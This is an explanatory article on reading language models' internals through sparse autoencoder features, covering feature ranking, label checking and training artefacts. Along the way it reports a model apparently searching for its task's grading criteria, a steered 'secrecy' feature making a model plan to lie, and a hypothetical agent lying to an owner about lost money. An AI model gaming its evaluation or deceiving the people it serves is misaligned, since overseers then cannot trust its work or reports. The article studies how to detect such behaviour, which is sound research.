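# Reading a model's thoughts from its top sparse autoencoder features: pitfalls and stronger evidence

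## What a sparse autoencoder readout shows

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rebuilds each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few components, called features, from a dictionary of thousands or millions. A person or a language model gives most features a short label, such as "Golden Gate Bridge" or "sadness". A readout lists the most active features on a passage, with their labels. In 2026, for example, Anthropic reported that a "strategic manipulation" feature was active in its model Claude Mythos Preview while the model searched a file system for the grading criteria of its task.

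A list of top features comes from a fairly simple calculation. Reading it as a record of what the model was thinking takes several further steps, each of which can fail.

### Tokens, activations and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes how the model turns each token into a list of numbers, passes the list through many layers, and produces a probability for every possible next token. In each layer, attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small neural network then processes each token's list separately. A token's list at a given layer is called an activation. In "New Orleans is in", the final-layer activation for "in" must contain the information that makes "Louisiana" more likely than "banana", because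 the model predicts the next token from that activation alone.

The layers share a running sum, the residual stream. Each layer reads from it and adds its output, so an activation from halfway through the model holds the combined output of all the earlier layers. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the Anthropic study that took SAEs from toy-sized models to a commercial one, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used the residual stream at the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. They chose it because it took less compute than the alternatives and because they expected the middle of the model to hold the interesting, abstract features. A readout from that layer leaves out anything the model computes in later layers.

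### Superposition

Reading an activation one neuron at a time mostly doesn't work, because individual neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things. A possible explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model stores concepts as directions in activation space and fits in more directions than the space has dimensions by letting them overlap. A space of 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to each other, but for far more that are nearly at right angles.

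*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), works through the smallest possible case, in which two features share a single number. The first feature raises the number by 1 when present, and the second lowers it by 1. Reading a positive value as the first feature and a negative value as the second is correct unless both are present, when the number is 0 and neither shows. If each feature independently appears on 1% of tokens, both appear on one token in 10,000, and this reading accounts for about 99% of each feature's variance. A purely linear reading, with no cut-off at zero, never accounts for more than half, however rare the features are.

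The packing works because most features are absent most of the time and because the reader discards small or negative values. But it causes interference, which means that a reading along one direction also picks up a little of every overlapping feature that is present.

This is still a hypothesis, which Templeton and colleagues called useful in practice but not much tested. Some results are also hard to reconcile with it. Shi and colleagues describe experiments in which the days of the week and the months of the year lay on circles, a shape that no single direction captures, although researchers disagree about how to interpret those circles.

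### The autoencoder

If activations really are sums of a few directions out of a large unknown set, then a network can try to learn the set from examples. An SAE has two parts, an encoder and a decoder:

$$f = \sigma\big(W_{enc}(x - b) + b_{enc}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f + b$$

Here $x$ is the activation and $f$ is a much longer list, with one strength for each feature in the dictionary. The function $\sigma$ sets most of those strengths to zero. (Engineers call $\sigma$ an "activation function", which is an unrelated use of "activation".) The columns of $W_{dec}$ are the feature directions. The decoder multiplies each direction by its strength, then adds the results and an offset $b$ to produce $\hat{x}$, the rebuilt activation. Templeton and colleagues left out the subtraction of $b$ in the encoder, which makes no substantive difference because $b_{enc}$ can compensate.

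Training adjusts all these numbers, over a very large sample of activations, to make the following loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The squared error favors accurate reconstruction. The sparsity penalty, which is the sum of the feature strengths multiplied by $\lambda$, favors using few features and using them weakly. Training uses no list of concepts. The features are whatever directions lowered the loss, and they are labeled afterwards.

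The original design takes $\sigma$ to be ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Because of its penalty, the loss goes down when an active feature gets weaker, even if the same features stay active. Feature strengths therefore come out systematically too low, which is called shrinkage. Gated SAEs address this by deciding whether a feature is active separately from estimating its strength, and by penalising only the decision. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) dropped the penalty in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. Their TopK design keeps the $k$ largest values on each token and sets the rest to zero. They used it to train a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4. BatchTopK applies the limit across a batch of tokens, so some tokens get more features than others. JumpReLU gives each feature its own learned threshold. Matryoshka SAEs also require nested portions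 of the dictionary to rebuild the activation on their own, which discourages narrow features from displacing general ones.

An SAE's design affects how many features the reader sees. A TopK SAE with $k = 64$, which *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used on two small open models, returns 64 features whether the input is a rich sentence or a stray comma. A JumpReLU SAE lets the number vary around a target.

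### A worked example

Suppose each activation has three numbers and the dictionary has six features, in three pairs with opposite directions. The offset is $b = (1, 2, 1)$. The encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, $b_{enc}$ is −0.5 for every feature, and $\sigma$ is ReLU. One token's activation is $x = (4, 3.5, 0.6)$, so $x - b = (3, 1.5, -0.4)$.

| Feature (label) | Direction | Value before ReLU | Strength |
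|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ("bridges") | (1, 0, 0) | 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 ("cooking") | (−1, 0, 0) | −3 − 0.5 = −3.5 | 0 |
| 3 ("California") | (0, 1, 0) | 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 ("contract law") | (0, −1, 0) | −1.5 − 0.5 = −2.0 | 0 |
| 5 ("past tense") | (0, 0, 1) | −0.4 − 0.5 = −0.9 | 0 |
| 6 ("questions") | (0, 0, −1) | 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 | 0 |

Two features are active. The decoder computes 2.5 × (1, 0, 0) + 1.0 × (0, 1, 0) + (1, 2, 1) and gets $\hat{x} = (3.5, 3, 1)$. The reconstruction error $x - \hat{x}$ is (0.5, 0.5, −0.4), and its squared length is 0.66. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the penalty adds 0.35, which brings the loss to 1.01. The readout for this token is "bridges, California".

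We can instead use a TopK SAE with the same directions and no $b_{enc}$. At $k = 1$ the readout is "bridges" alone, at strength 3, and the squared error rises to 2.41. At $k = 3$ the readout is "bridges, California, questions", and the rebuild is exact. The model's activation is identical in all three cases, so whether "questions" appears depends on a setting the researcher chose.

Two standard numbers describe how an SAE strikes this balance. L0 is the average number of features active on one token; the ReLU example contributes a count of 2. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) compares the error with what a very lazy guess would achieve, namely predicting the average activation $\bar{x}$ every time:

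$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\text{average of } \|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\text{average of } \|x - \bar{x}\|^2}$$

If $b$ equals the average activation, the ReLU example contributes 0.66 to the numerator and 11.41 to the denominator, so about 6% is unexplained. The TopK version with $k = 1$ leaves 21% unexplained.

Templeton and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet. In each SAE, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance, so the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) was at most 0.35. In a sample of 10 million tokens, about 65% of the largest SAE's features were never active, and only roughly 12 million were active at least once.

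A sparse autoencoder can have a good L0 and a good FVU without having meaningful features. In an extreme case described by Gao and colleagues, an infinitely wide dictionary could have a separate feature for every possible activation. It would reconstruct every activation perfectly using one feature per token, but reveal no structure.

### From strengths to a readout

To produce a readout, a researcher runs the model on a passage, records each token's activation at the layer where the SAE was fitted, and passes each activation through the encoder. The result is a table of feature strengths, mostly zeros, with a row for every token and a column for every feature. To read a single token, the researcher sorts its row by strength. To read a whole passage, the researcher first reduces each column to one number, usually its average or maximum, and then sorts those numbers.

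"Scaling Monosemanticity", by Templeton and colleagues, lists the top features for the token "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge". The strongest was the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. Below it were features for the word "bridge" in several languages, words in phrases involving "Golden Gate", "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and landmarks like Machu Picchu and Times Square. The list is sensible but repetitive, and three of the five features concern the wording as much as the bridge. Templeton and colleagues note that the top features on a prompt often relate to syntax, punctuation or specific words rather than the concept the researcher had in mind.

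A feature's label comes from text other than the passage under study. A person, or more often a language model, looks at the passages in a large dataset where the feature was strongest, called its top-activating examples, and writes a phrase that seems to cover them. Separate tests score how well the phrase predicts the feature's behaviour. A typical display shows the passage under study, with its tokens shaded by the feature's strength, beside the label and several top-activating examples. Anthropic's displays for Mythos Preview also list the output tokens that the feature most affects.

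A feature's examples deserve at least as much attention as its label. One Claude 3 Sonnet feature is labeled "treacherous turns", an AI safety term for a system that behaves well until it is strong enough to stop cooperating. Its top-activating examples include complaints about companies that win users over and then introduce advertisements. The label isn't exactly wrong, but a reader who saw it without the examples wouldn't think of complaints like these.

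### Four claims that people rest on a readout

People use the same few lines of output to support quite different statements. In order of rising strength:

1. The activation contains this direction.
2. The model represents this concept.
3. The model uses the concept in producing its output.
4. The model believes or intends something that involves the concept.

The encoder returned a positive number for the feature, and anyone with the same model and SAE can check that number. This nearly establishes that the activation contains the feature's direction, but interference leaves some doubt, since part of the feature's strength may come from overlapping features.

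If we say that the model represents the concept, we also claim that the label fits the feature and that the direction belongs to the model, rather than being an artefact of how the SAE divided the activations. Shi and colleagues call an SAE's units "latents" instead of the more common "features" because the method has not yet established that these units match the model's own features.

Saying that a model uses a feature is a causal claim, and how strongly the feature activates is a poor guide to whether it's true. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is". They set each active feature to zero in turn, a procedure called ablation, and measured how much the model's preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany" changed. As one might hope, the features with the largest effects were those for Kobe Bryant, California,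 capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. Ranked by activation strength, the Lakers feature was 70th, California 97th and Los Angeles 162nd. Only three of the ten strongest features were among the ten with the largest effect. They call the example somewhat cherry-picked, which seems right about how neatly the causal features line up, but it still shows that a list of the ten strongest features can miss most of those with the largest effects.

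The survey by Shi and colleagues grades evidence about features on a six-level scale. The first level requires that something about the feature be statistically present in the activation. The fifth requires that an intervention on the feature change behaviour through the claimed pathway, and the sixth requires an account that predicts results it was not fitted to. No level concerns belief or intention, so evidence could meet all six without showing what the model is aiming at.

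### Concepts, beliefs and intentions

The last of the four claims is a different kind of claim because it is about more than concepts. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) distinguishes concepts, propositions and attitudes. *Bridge* is a concept. *The bridge is large* is a proposition, which can be true or false. Belief, desire and supposition are attitudes that a system can take towards a proposition. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active in a model, the model may be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Even if we knew the complete proposition, we still wouldn't know the attitude. A system that believes a war has started is in a very different state from one that has a war as its goal.

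A readout is at best a list of concepts. Even if "negation" were on the list, the readout wouldn't show what was being negated. Chalmers thinks some features may stand for whole propositions, such as *this code is unsafe*, or for attitudes such as uncertainty. But he rules out every proposition having its own feature, and he finds no clear sign in the published work that SAEs pick out goals. Some labeled features may not represent concepts at all. A "sycophancy" feature is active when a model flatters, but a model can flatter without having the concept of sycophancy.

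On one standard philosophical view, set out in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), a system believes a claim only if it has an internal state that represents the claim and plays the right causal role. *Are language models rational?* (2024) adds that a belief is defective if it is false. Many other representations can be false without being defective. For example, a novelist who imagines a murder has made no mistake if no murder took place. Herrmann and Levinstein turn requirements of this sort into four conditions for a belief-like representation in a language model. It should be accurate on questions the model should be able to answer, coherent across logically related statements, uniform across subjects, and used by the model in producing its output. All four are matters of degree, and a single feature on a single passage can do little to satisfy any of them.

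None of this depends on whether language models have minds. Chalmers suggests speaking of goals and models of the world in the thin sense in which a thermostat has a goal. Even in that sense, representing a temperature is different from aiming at it.

### One feature, four situations

Suppose that a dictionary contains a feature labelled "deception", that the label is accurate, and that the feature is strong on the word "safe" in "the money is safe". The speaker of that sentence knows that the money is gone. A model could meet or produce the sentence in at least four ways:

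- A user pastes in a chapter of a novel and asks for a summary. The model is reading about deception.
- A user asks for a crime story, and the model gives the line to an embezzler. The model is writing fiction.
- A bank has the model check its staff's messages for fraud, and this message looks false against the accounts. The model is recognising deception in someone else.
- The model manages an account, has lost the money through its own error, and is drafting a message to the owner. The model is deceiving, or about to.

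In each of these cases, handling the text well depends on registering that a statement is false and that the speaker knows it, so a single direction could serve for all four. The encoder would then return one number for the feature, and the readout would show the same "deception" label each time, without indicating who is deceiving whom or whether the deception is real. The rest of the activation may well contain that information, perhaps in other features or in the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

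Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs on text that included none of the human–assistant dialogue Claude sees in use, so the features for scheming came from other kinds of writing. The examples that activate the "biding time / hiding strength" feature most strongly are mostly dialogue and narrative about people waiting for their moment or for revenge. When Anthropic later searched training transcripts of Mythos Preview for features of concern, it had to discard whole groups of transcripts in which a feature was active only because the model was reading about the concept or writing a character who invoked it.

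### The caution of 2024

Templeton and colleagues, who first found such features in a commercial model, made many of the same points in May 2024. They reported features for backdoors in code, bias, sycophancy, deception, power-seeking and biological weapons, but asked readers not to infer much from the features' existence, because knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. The features did not surprise them, since the model's training text contained many stories of betrayal, yes-men and killer robots. They also wrote that they had not shown any of the features to be useful for safety, though they thought many plausibly could be.

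"Scaling Monosemanticity" reports steering experiments as well as activation strengths. When the researchers forced the "secrecy" feature to five times its normal maximum, the model planned to lie to the user. This is evidence that the feature can produce deceptive behaviour, but it doesn't show how often the feature does so at ordinary strengths. The paper makes the same point about a feature for hatred and slurs. Forcing that feature to 20 times its maximum produced racist text, but this did not mean that the model would write such text in normal operation.

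Their most careful warning concerned questions users might ask the model about itself. The authors took the features that were strongest across a set of such questions and removed any that were also active on a similar question about the weather. The remaining features related to robots, destructive AI, consciousness, entrapment, and ghosts or spirits. The authors suggested mundane reasons why such features might be active, although someone could present the list unaltered as the model's self-portrait. A feature for harmful AI might be active because the model is explaining that its training was meant to make it harmless, and features for emotions might be active because it is telling the user that it has none.

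## Choosing which features to look at

A readout can show only a few of the features active on a token, so someone has to choose how to rank them. The obvious way is to sort by activation strength. There are at least five other ways, and the resulting lists can overlap very little.

### Six meanings of "top"

Return to the model that has lost the money in the account it manages. It writes to the owner: "I have checked, and the money is safe." A TopK SAE with $k = 64$ reads the activation at "safe" and returns 64 active features. A researcher could rank them by:

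- **Raw activation**, which is the feature's strength.
- **Relative activation**, the strength divided by the highest strength that the feature reaches on a large sample of text.
- **Rarity-weighted activation**, the strength multiplied by a factor that grows as the feature gets rarer. Here the factor is $\log_{10}(1/p)$, where $p$ is the share of all tokens on which the feature is active.
- **Contrast**, the strength minus the feature's strength on a comparison text. Here that is the same sentence, written when the money really is there.
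- **Attribution**, the strength multiplied by the slope of some output, meaning how much the output would change per unit of the feature. Here the output is the model's preference, in log-odds, for starting its next sentence with "Don't" (as in "Don't worry") over "Actually".
- **Ablation effect**, the amount by which the same output falls when the researcher ablates the feature.

The table gives invented numbers for ten of the features, with each rule's top five in bold. The other 54 each have a strength of 3 and are not in any top five. Attribution and ablation effects are ranked by absolute value.

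| Feature (label) | Share of tokens | Raw | Relative | Rarity | Contrast | Attribution | Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "position in text" | 50% | **20** | 0.40 | 6.0 | 0 | 0 | **0.70** |
| "content words" | 40% | **16** | **0.80** | 6.4 | 0 | 0 | **0.40** |
| "formal prose" | 25% | **12** | 0.30 | 7.2 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| "clause about to end" | 10% | **10** | 0.40 | 10 | **1** | **0.30** | 0.25 |
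| "the word 'safe'" | 0.1% | **9** | **0.90** | **27** | 0 | **0.45** | 0.30 |
| "bank accounts" | 0.1% | 8 | **0.50** | **24** | 0 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| "reassurance" | 1% | 7 | **0.70** | 14 | **2** | **1.40** | **1.20** |
| "false statements" | 0.1% | 6 | 0.30 | **18** | **6** | **−0.60** | **−0.50** |
| "missing money" | 0.01% | 5 | **0.63** | **20** | **5** | −0.20 | −0.15 |
| "secrecy" | 0.01% | 4 | 0.10 | **16** | **4** | **0.80** | **0.60** |
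| Top five's share of the rebuilt activation | | 59% | 29% | 13% | 14% | 17% | 46% |

The "missing money" feature, for example, has a strength of 5, and its highest strength anywhere is 8, so its relative activation is 0.63. It is active on one token in 10,000, so its rarity factor is 4 and its weighted score is 20. It is inactive in the comparison text, so its contrast is 5. Each extra unit of strength lowers the preference for "Don't" by 0.04, so its attribution is −0.20.

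No feature is in all six lists. From the same activation, a reader would think the model was occupied with grammar if they saw only the raw list, but that it was lying if they saw "false statements, missing money, secrecy" in the contrast list. The contrast list is also weaker evidence of lying than it looks, because the two texts differ precisely in whether the statement is true.

The last row of the table assumes that the feature directions are at right angles, so the squared length of the rebuilt activation (without the offset) is the sum of the squared strengths, 1,657. The raw top five features contribute 981 (59%) of that sum. The contrast top five contribute 226 (14%), about half as much as the 54 unnamed features combined. So the lists that are most interesting to read may describe only a small part of the rebuilt activation, which itself leaves out part of the original.

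### Common, rare and influential features

Common features also tend to dominate raw rankings outside chatbots. *Decoding Dense Embeddings* (2025) applies an SAE to a search engine's numerical summaries of documents. For a passage about the cost of living in the 1960s, general features such as "Definitions and concept distinctions in text" dominated the raw ranking, but rarity weighting moved "Historical financial and social benchmarks circa 1960" to the top. *Visual Words Meet BM25* (2026) reports that in SAEs trained on images, under 2% of the active features appeared in more than half of the images, but that these would dominate the scores without rarity weighting.

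Weighting features by rarity can help a lot. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) tests SAE features on matching mathematical statements across different proof languages. Unweighted features did worse than the model's ordinary activations in 15 of 18 comparisons, while rarity-weighted ones beat every alternative at each layer and dictionary size in the ablation tests. These are all matching tasks, though, where a rare feature helps because it distinguishes one item from another, which doesn't make it important to the model. Rarity weighting also promotes some of the less dependable features. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the features that fail to reappear in another training run are mostly rare ones triggered by surface details of the text.

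Relative activation makes features with different scales comparable, but it depends on the sample that supplied the maximum. If a feature was barely active in that sample, an ordinary activation will look extreme. Contrast removes whatever two texts share, including most grammar, but with millions of features, a few will differ between any two texts by chance.

None of these four rules uses the model's output. Attribution does, and it is cheap, because one backward pass through the model gives the slopes for every feature at once. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, scored feature $i$ on token $t$ as

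$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\big((a_t - \bar{a}) \cdot d_i\big)$$

where $a_t$ is the activation, $\bar{a}$ the average activation over many prompts, $d_i$ the feature's direction, and $g_t$ the gradient of the loss on a particular completion. A feature scores high if the activation contains more of it than usual and if that excess made the completion more likely. They averaged the score over the prompt's tokens, then subtracted the average for a second completion that lacked the behaviour they were studying.

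They tried this on a model that had become broadly misaligned after training on false health information, using 35 pairs of good and bad completions. They also ranked features by how much their activation differed between this model and a well-behaved one. The top 100 features by attribution included more that could steer a model towards or away from misbehaviour than the top 100 by activation difference. The same was true for a model that validated users' beliefs too readily. The two rankings aren't strictly comparable, since one contrasts two completions and the other contrasts two models. The top feature by attribution was the same for both models and had the strongest steering effect. The text that activated it most strongly was heated political commentary, so a reader looking for "deception" would probably have skipped this feature.

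Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, give an example of how far the two kinds of ranking can diverge. Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Removing the feature ranked first by statistical association with the answer barely changed that probability, while removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. They picked this example after seeing their results, so their totals across four models matter more. Slopes predicted the direction of an ablation's effect in 91–97% of the cases that had any effect, while association predicted it correctly in 17–35%.

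*SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) separates features that match the input from features that affect what the model writes, and reports that input features steer poorly even when they look relevant. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also reports that the features with the highest statistical scores are not the best set for steering.

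Attribution assumes that the output changes in proportion to a feature's strength, so it fails where that doesn't hold. Guo and colleagues found it accurate for small changes and still useful for changes as large as a feature's highest strength. For changes five times that size, it was usually off by more than half. Ablation measures the change in output directly, but it requires one run of the model per feature. On the Kobe Bryant prompt, eight of the ten features with the largest attributions were also among the ten with the largest ablation effects, a far better match than raw strength gave. Both methods rank features for one chosen output, so a feature that matters for a different output can score zero.

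### Dense features

The features at the top of the invented raw list, such as "position in text", are dense, which usually means active on more than 10% of all tokens. Dense features crowd raw rankings because nearly every token activates some of them, often strongly. The text that activates them most tends to look random, and many researchers have suspected that they are a by-product of training.

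In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested that suspicion on Gemma 2 2B. They removed the directions covered by an SAE's dense features from the model's activations, then trained a new SAE on what remained, and it learned almost no dense features. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary features, the new SAE learned dense features again. So dense features come from the model's activations and not just from how the SAE is trained.

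Dense features also tend to come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. A feature's strength can't be negative, so an SAE needs two features to cover a quantity that goes both ways, and on most tokens one of the two may be active. Sun and colleagues identified several things that such features track:

- the token's distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text;
- whether the token is a content word (a noun, verb, adjective or adverb) or a function word such as "the";
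- how uncertain the model is about the next token;
- the first letter of the next token, mostly in the final layer;
- which of a passage's topics is current.

Topic features seem to change meaning from one text to another. In one text, a feature was active on a stretch about a casino and its opposite on a stretch about finding a buyer. In another, the same two features separated healthcare from a press conference. The researchers strengthened one feature of such a pair and had a language model judge which feature's examples the new text resembled. The judge could usually tell when the examples came from the same passage, and only 2–5% of its verdicts were "unclear". With examples from other passages, 53–80% were. If these features do take their meaning from the passage, no fixed label can be right for them, but Sun and colleagues allow that they may instead have a constant meaning that is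 hard to put into words.

Filtering out features active on 10% of tokens or more is often reasonable for finding the subject of a passage. On the invented token, though, this filter removes four of the raw top five features and 54% of the rebuilt activation. It would also remove a feature that tracks uncertainty, which is a problem if the question is whether the model was confident. It would be better to list dense features separately than to drop them silently.

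However, some dense features may not reflect real signals. Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense features they found, mostly in a single model, and they suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse ones. The SAE's settings also affect how many dense features appear. On GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues saw many of them once they allowed about 256 active features per token, and especially at 512, where the features also seemed noticeably harder to interpret.

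### Massive activations

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) showed that in many models, ranking features by ablation effect mostly picks out artifacts of training, even though ablation measures what each feature does.

The problem comes from a few tokens, often the first in a text, whose activations contain extremely large values. These massive activations are part of how models create attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a lot of attention regardless of their meaning. Variance depends on squared distances from the mean, so a few extreme tokens are enough to make one direction, the first principal component (PC1), account for most of it. In the middle layers of the ten models in the study, PC1 accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance.

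An SAE therefore has to rebuild PC1 well, but it can do so in endlessly many ways. Suppose that PC1 is the direction (1, 0, 0) and a token has 12 units of it:

$$12\,(1,0,0) = 10\,(0.6,\,0.8,\,0) + 10\,(0.6,\,-0.8,\,0) = 10\,(0.6,\,0,\,0.8) + 10\,(0.6,\,0,\,-0.8)$$

One feature can represent a direction alone, or two can represent it together if their perpendicular components cancel. Each version reconstructs the direction exactly, and the training objective of a TopK SAE doesn't favor any of them as long as the SAE stays within its limit of $k$ features. Which one it learns depends on its random initialization. Delisle and Tan call features that jointly represent a direction "tiles".

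Tiles look important under ablation because their sideways parts no longer cancel when one is removed. Deleting the first feature of the first pair leaves (6, −8, 0), which has −8 in a direction where the original had 0. In four of the models, removing only the sideways parts of the top 50 features reproduced 88–100% of the damage.

To measure how common this was, Delisle and Tan trained several TopK SAEs on each model from different random starts, with 64 active features per token. They ranked features by how much ablating each one worsened the model's predictions. They counted a feature as matched in another run if that run had a feature pointing in a similar direction (a cosine of at least 0.7). In the five worst-affected models (GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and three sizes of Pythia), an average of about 47 of the 50 most important features had no match. Among 50 features chosen at random, 19 to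 27 would have had no match.

That ranking covers a large body of text, so the top 50 features on a given passage may not include 47 tiles. The number depends on the tokens. On tokens with massive activations, about 63 of the 64 active features in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen were at least slightly aligned with PC1. On ordinary tokens, the average was about 3 in GPT-2 and 1 in Pythia-1.4B, but 27 in Qwen.

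#### How 99.96% can hide 33%

PC1 also distorts the standard measure of how complete a dictionary is. If PC1 holds a share $w_1$ of the variance, then

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w_1\,\text{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1 - w_1)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}}$$

For Qwen-2.5-7B, $w_1$ was 99.888%, leaving 0.112% of the variance outside PC1. The SAEs rebuilt PC1 almost perfectly but failed to rebuild 33.0% of the rest. The unexplained share of the total variance was therefore about 0.00112 × 0.330 = 0.00037, or 0.037%, so the SAEs explained 99.96%. That score almost entirely reflects how well they rebuilt PC1. In the other directions, where a reader would expect to find most of the meaning, the unexplained share was about 890 times the overall 0.037%.

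#### The repair, and where it isn't needed

Delisle and Tan fix this with a method they call a bypass. They subtract the part of each activation that lies along the first principal component (PC1), train the SAE on the remainder, and add the PC1 part back afterwards. In the models with the problem, the share of top-50 features with a match rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Error outside PC1 fell in every model, by a third in Qwen and by less than 5% in the others.

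A version that takes less compute works on an existing SAE by leaving features out of the ranking if their squared cosine with PC1 is above 0.01. This excludes 0.7–3.9% of the active dictionary, and 77.5–96% of the new top 50 have a match. The new lists were also more useful in a test of whether editing five top features could switch a sentence between "is" and "are". Success rose from 0% to 32% on Pythia-1.4B but reached only 9% on GPT-2, so stable features are not always the relevant ones. With either version, the share of all features with a match stayed between 44% and 68%, so the dictionary as a whole is still not stable.

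The problem is absent in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, where PC1 holds 78% and 70% of the variance and about nine in ten top features had a match without any repair. The Llama models fall in between. The problem also depends on the type of SAE. ReLU SAEs with a sparsity penalty had matches for 95–100% of their top 50 features in every model, because the penalty discourages tiles. In the example above, one aligned feature needs 12 units of strength, while a pair needs 20. TopK and BatchTopK SAEs had the problem, as did the JumpReLU variant that Delisle and Tan trained. Gated SAEs varied, with matches for 11% of top features on GPT-2 and 99% on Llama-3.1-8B. Adding a small penalty on strength to a TopK SAE for GPT-2 raised the share with a match from 6% to 95% with almost no loss of accuracy.

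Many researchers use SAEs released by others, and several of these look better. For Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, the error outside PC1 was typically only 2–5% higher than the total error. For Gemma Scope 2, it was about twice the total. For Qwen Scope, it was about 99 times the total, but nearly all of that gap at the early and middle layers disappeared when Delisle and Tan left out the 0.8% of tokens with extreme activations. These comparisons measure only reconstruction, not whether the top features of the released SAEs would recur in another run.

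### Layer, token and passage

How much this affects a readout depends on which layer it comes from. In Pythia-160M, PC1 accounts for 5% of the variance at the input, about 93% in the middle layers and 45% near the end. In Gemma 2 2B, Sun and colleagues found that dense features in early layers mostly follow position and word type, those in the middle are more conceptual, and those in the last layers help control the output. The raw top five features from the final layer may therefore be largely about the spelling of the next word. If a claim rests on one layer, it helps to know whether the researcher chose that layer before or after seeing the features.

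The choice of token matters as much. Leaving out the first token of each text, with no retraining, raised the share of GPT-2's top 50 features that had a match from 5.5% to 70%. It also cut the first principal component's share of the variance in Llama-3.1-8B from 97% to 3%. It made almost no difference in Qwen-2.5-7B, because that model's massive activations are not confined to the first token.

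Researchers often read only the last token's features, but features on earlier tokens can also affect the prediction through attention. For about a third of the features that Guo and colleagues selected in GPT-2 and the two Gemma models, reading only the last token suggested little or no effect, but the slopes showed an effect. Almost none of these features were ever active on the last token.

Over a whole passage, the ranking also depends on whether the researcher uses each feature's maximum or mean strength. The maximum favours brief spikes, while the mean favours steady activity. In a 200-token passage, a feature with strength 20 on a single token has a maximum of 20 and a mean of 0.1, while a feature with strength 3 throughout scores 3 on both. A feature with strength 2,000 on the first token alone ranks above both by either measure, with a maximum of 2,000 and a mean of 10. The maximum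 also tends to grow with passage length, because each feature has more chances to spike.

*Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) reports that this choice has a significant effect on classifiers built from SAE features. When Delisle and Tan used 20 features to sort texts by sentiment, topic or emotion, averaging over the tokens gave accuracies 8 to 18 percentage points higher than using the last token, depending on the model. That is a good reason to average when the question is what a text is about. But averaging over 200 tokens would mostly obscure whether the model registered a falsehood at the one token where it wrote "safe".

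## Checking a feature's label

Readers mostly see labels, whichever ranking a researcher uses. In the invented message about the money, the model looks dishonest largely because of the word "secrecy". But a label like this is usually a language model's description of other text, and it may be wrong.

### How a feature gets its label

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) set out the standard procedure in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, runs a version of their code. The procedure has three steps:

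1. Run the model on a large sample of text and record where each feature is active. Paulo and colleagues used 10 million tokens of web text. In a dictionary of 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, about 15% of the features were never active in that sample, which left nothing to describe.
2. Show a language model some snippets in which the feature was active, and ask for a short description. Paulo and colleagues showed Llama 3.1 70B 40 snippets of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed. If a feature depends on something 100 tokens earlier, the snippet doesn't contain it.
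3. Give the description and some new snippets to a language model, the scorer, and measure how well it predicts where the feature is active.

The third step has several versions. In detection, the scorer reads a snippet and decides whether the feature is active anywhere in it. In fuzzing, some tokens in the snippet are marked, and the scorer decides whether they fit the label. In simulation, which OpenAI introduced in 2023 for labelling single neurons, the scorer predicts the feature's strength on every token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual strengths. Intervention scoring instead tests labels that describe how the feature affects the model's output.

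The median label scores about 0.75 on both detection and fuzzing, where guessing gives 0.5. A label taken from a random other feature scores about 0.51. A typical label is therefore much better than chance, but the scorer using it is still wrong about a quarter of the time.

The same label can also score well on one method and poorly on another, so if a report gives only one score per label, it matters which one. One label, for verbs that link a subject to further information, scored 0.9 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection, because the scorer could identify the right verbs when they were marked but couldn't predict which sentences would activate the feature. Another label, for web addresses containing query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation, because the scorer could predict that the feature was active on links, but not on which part of a link.

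### What the strongest examples leave out

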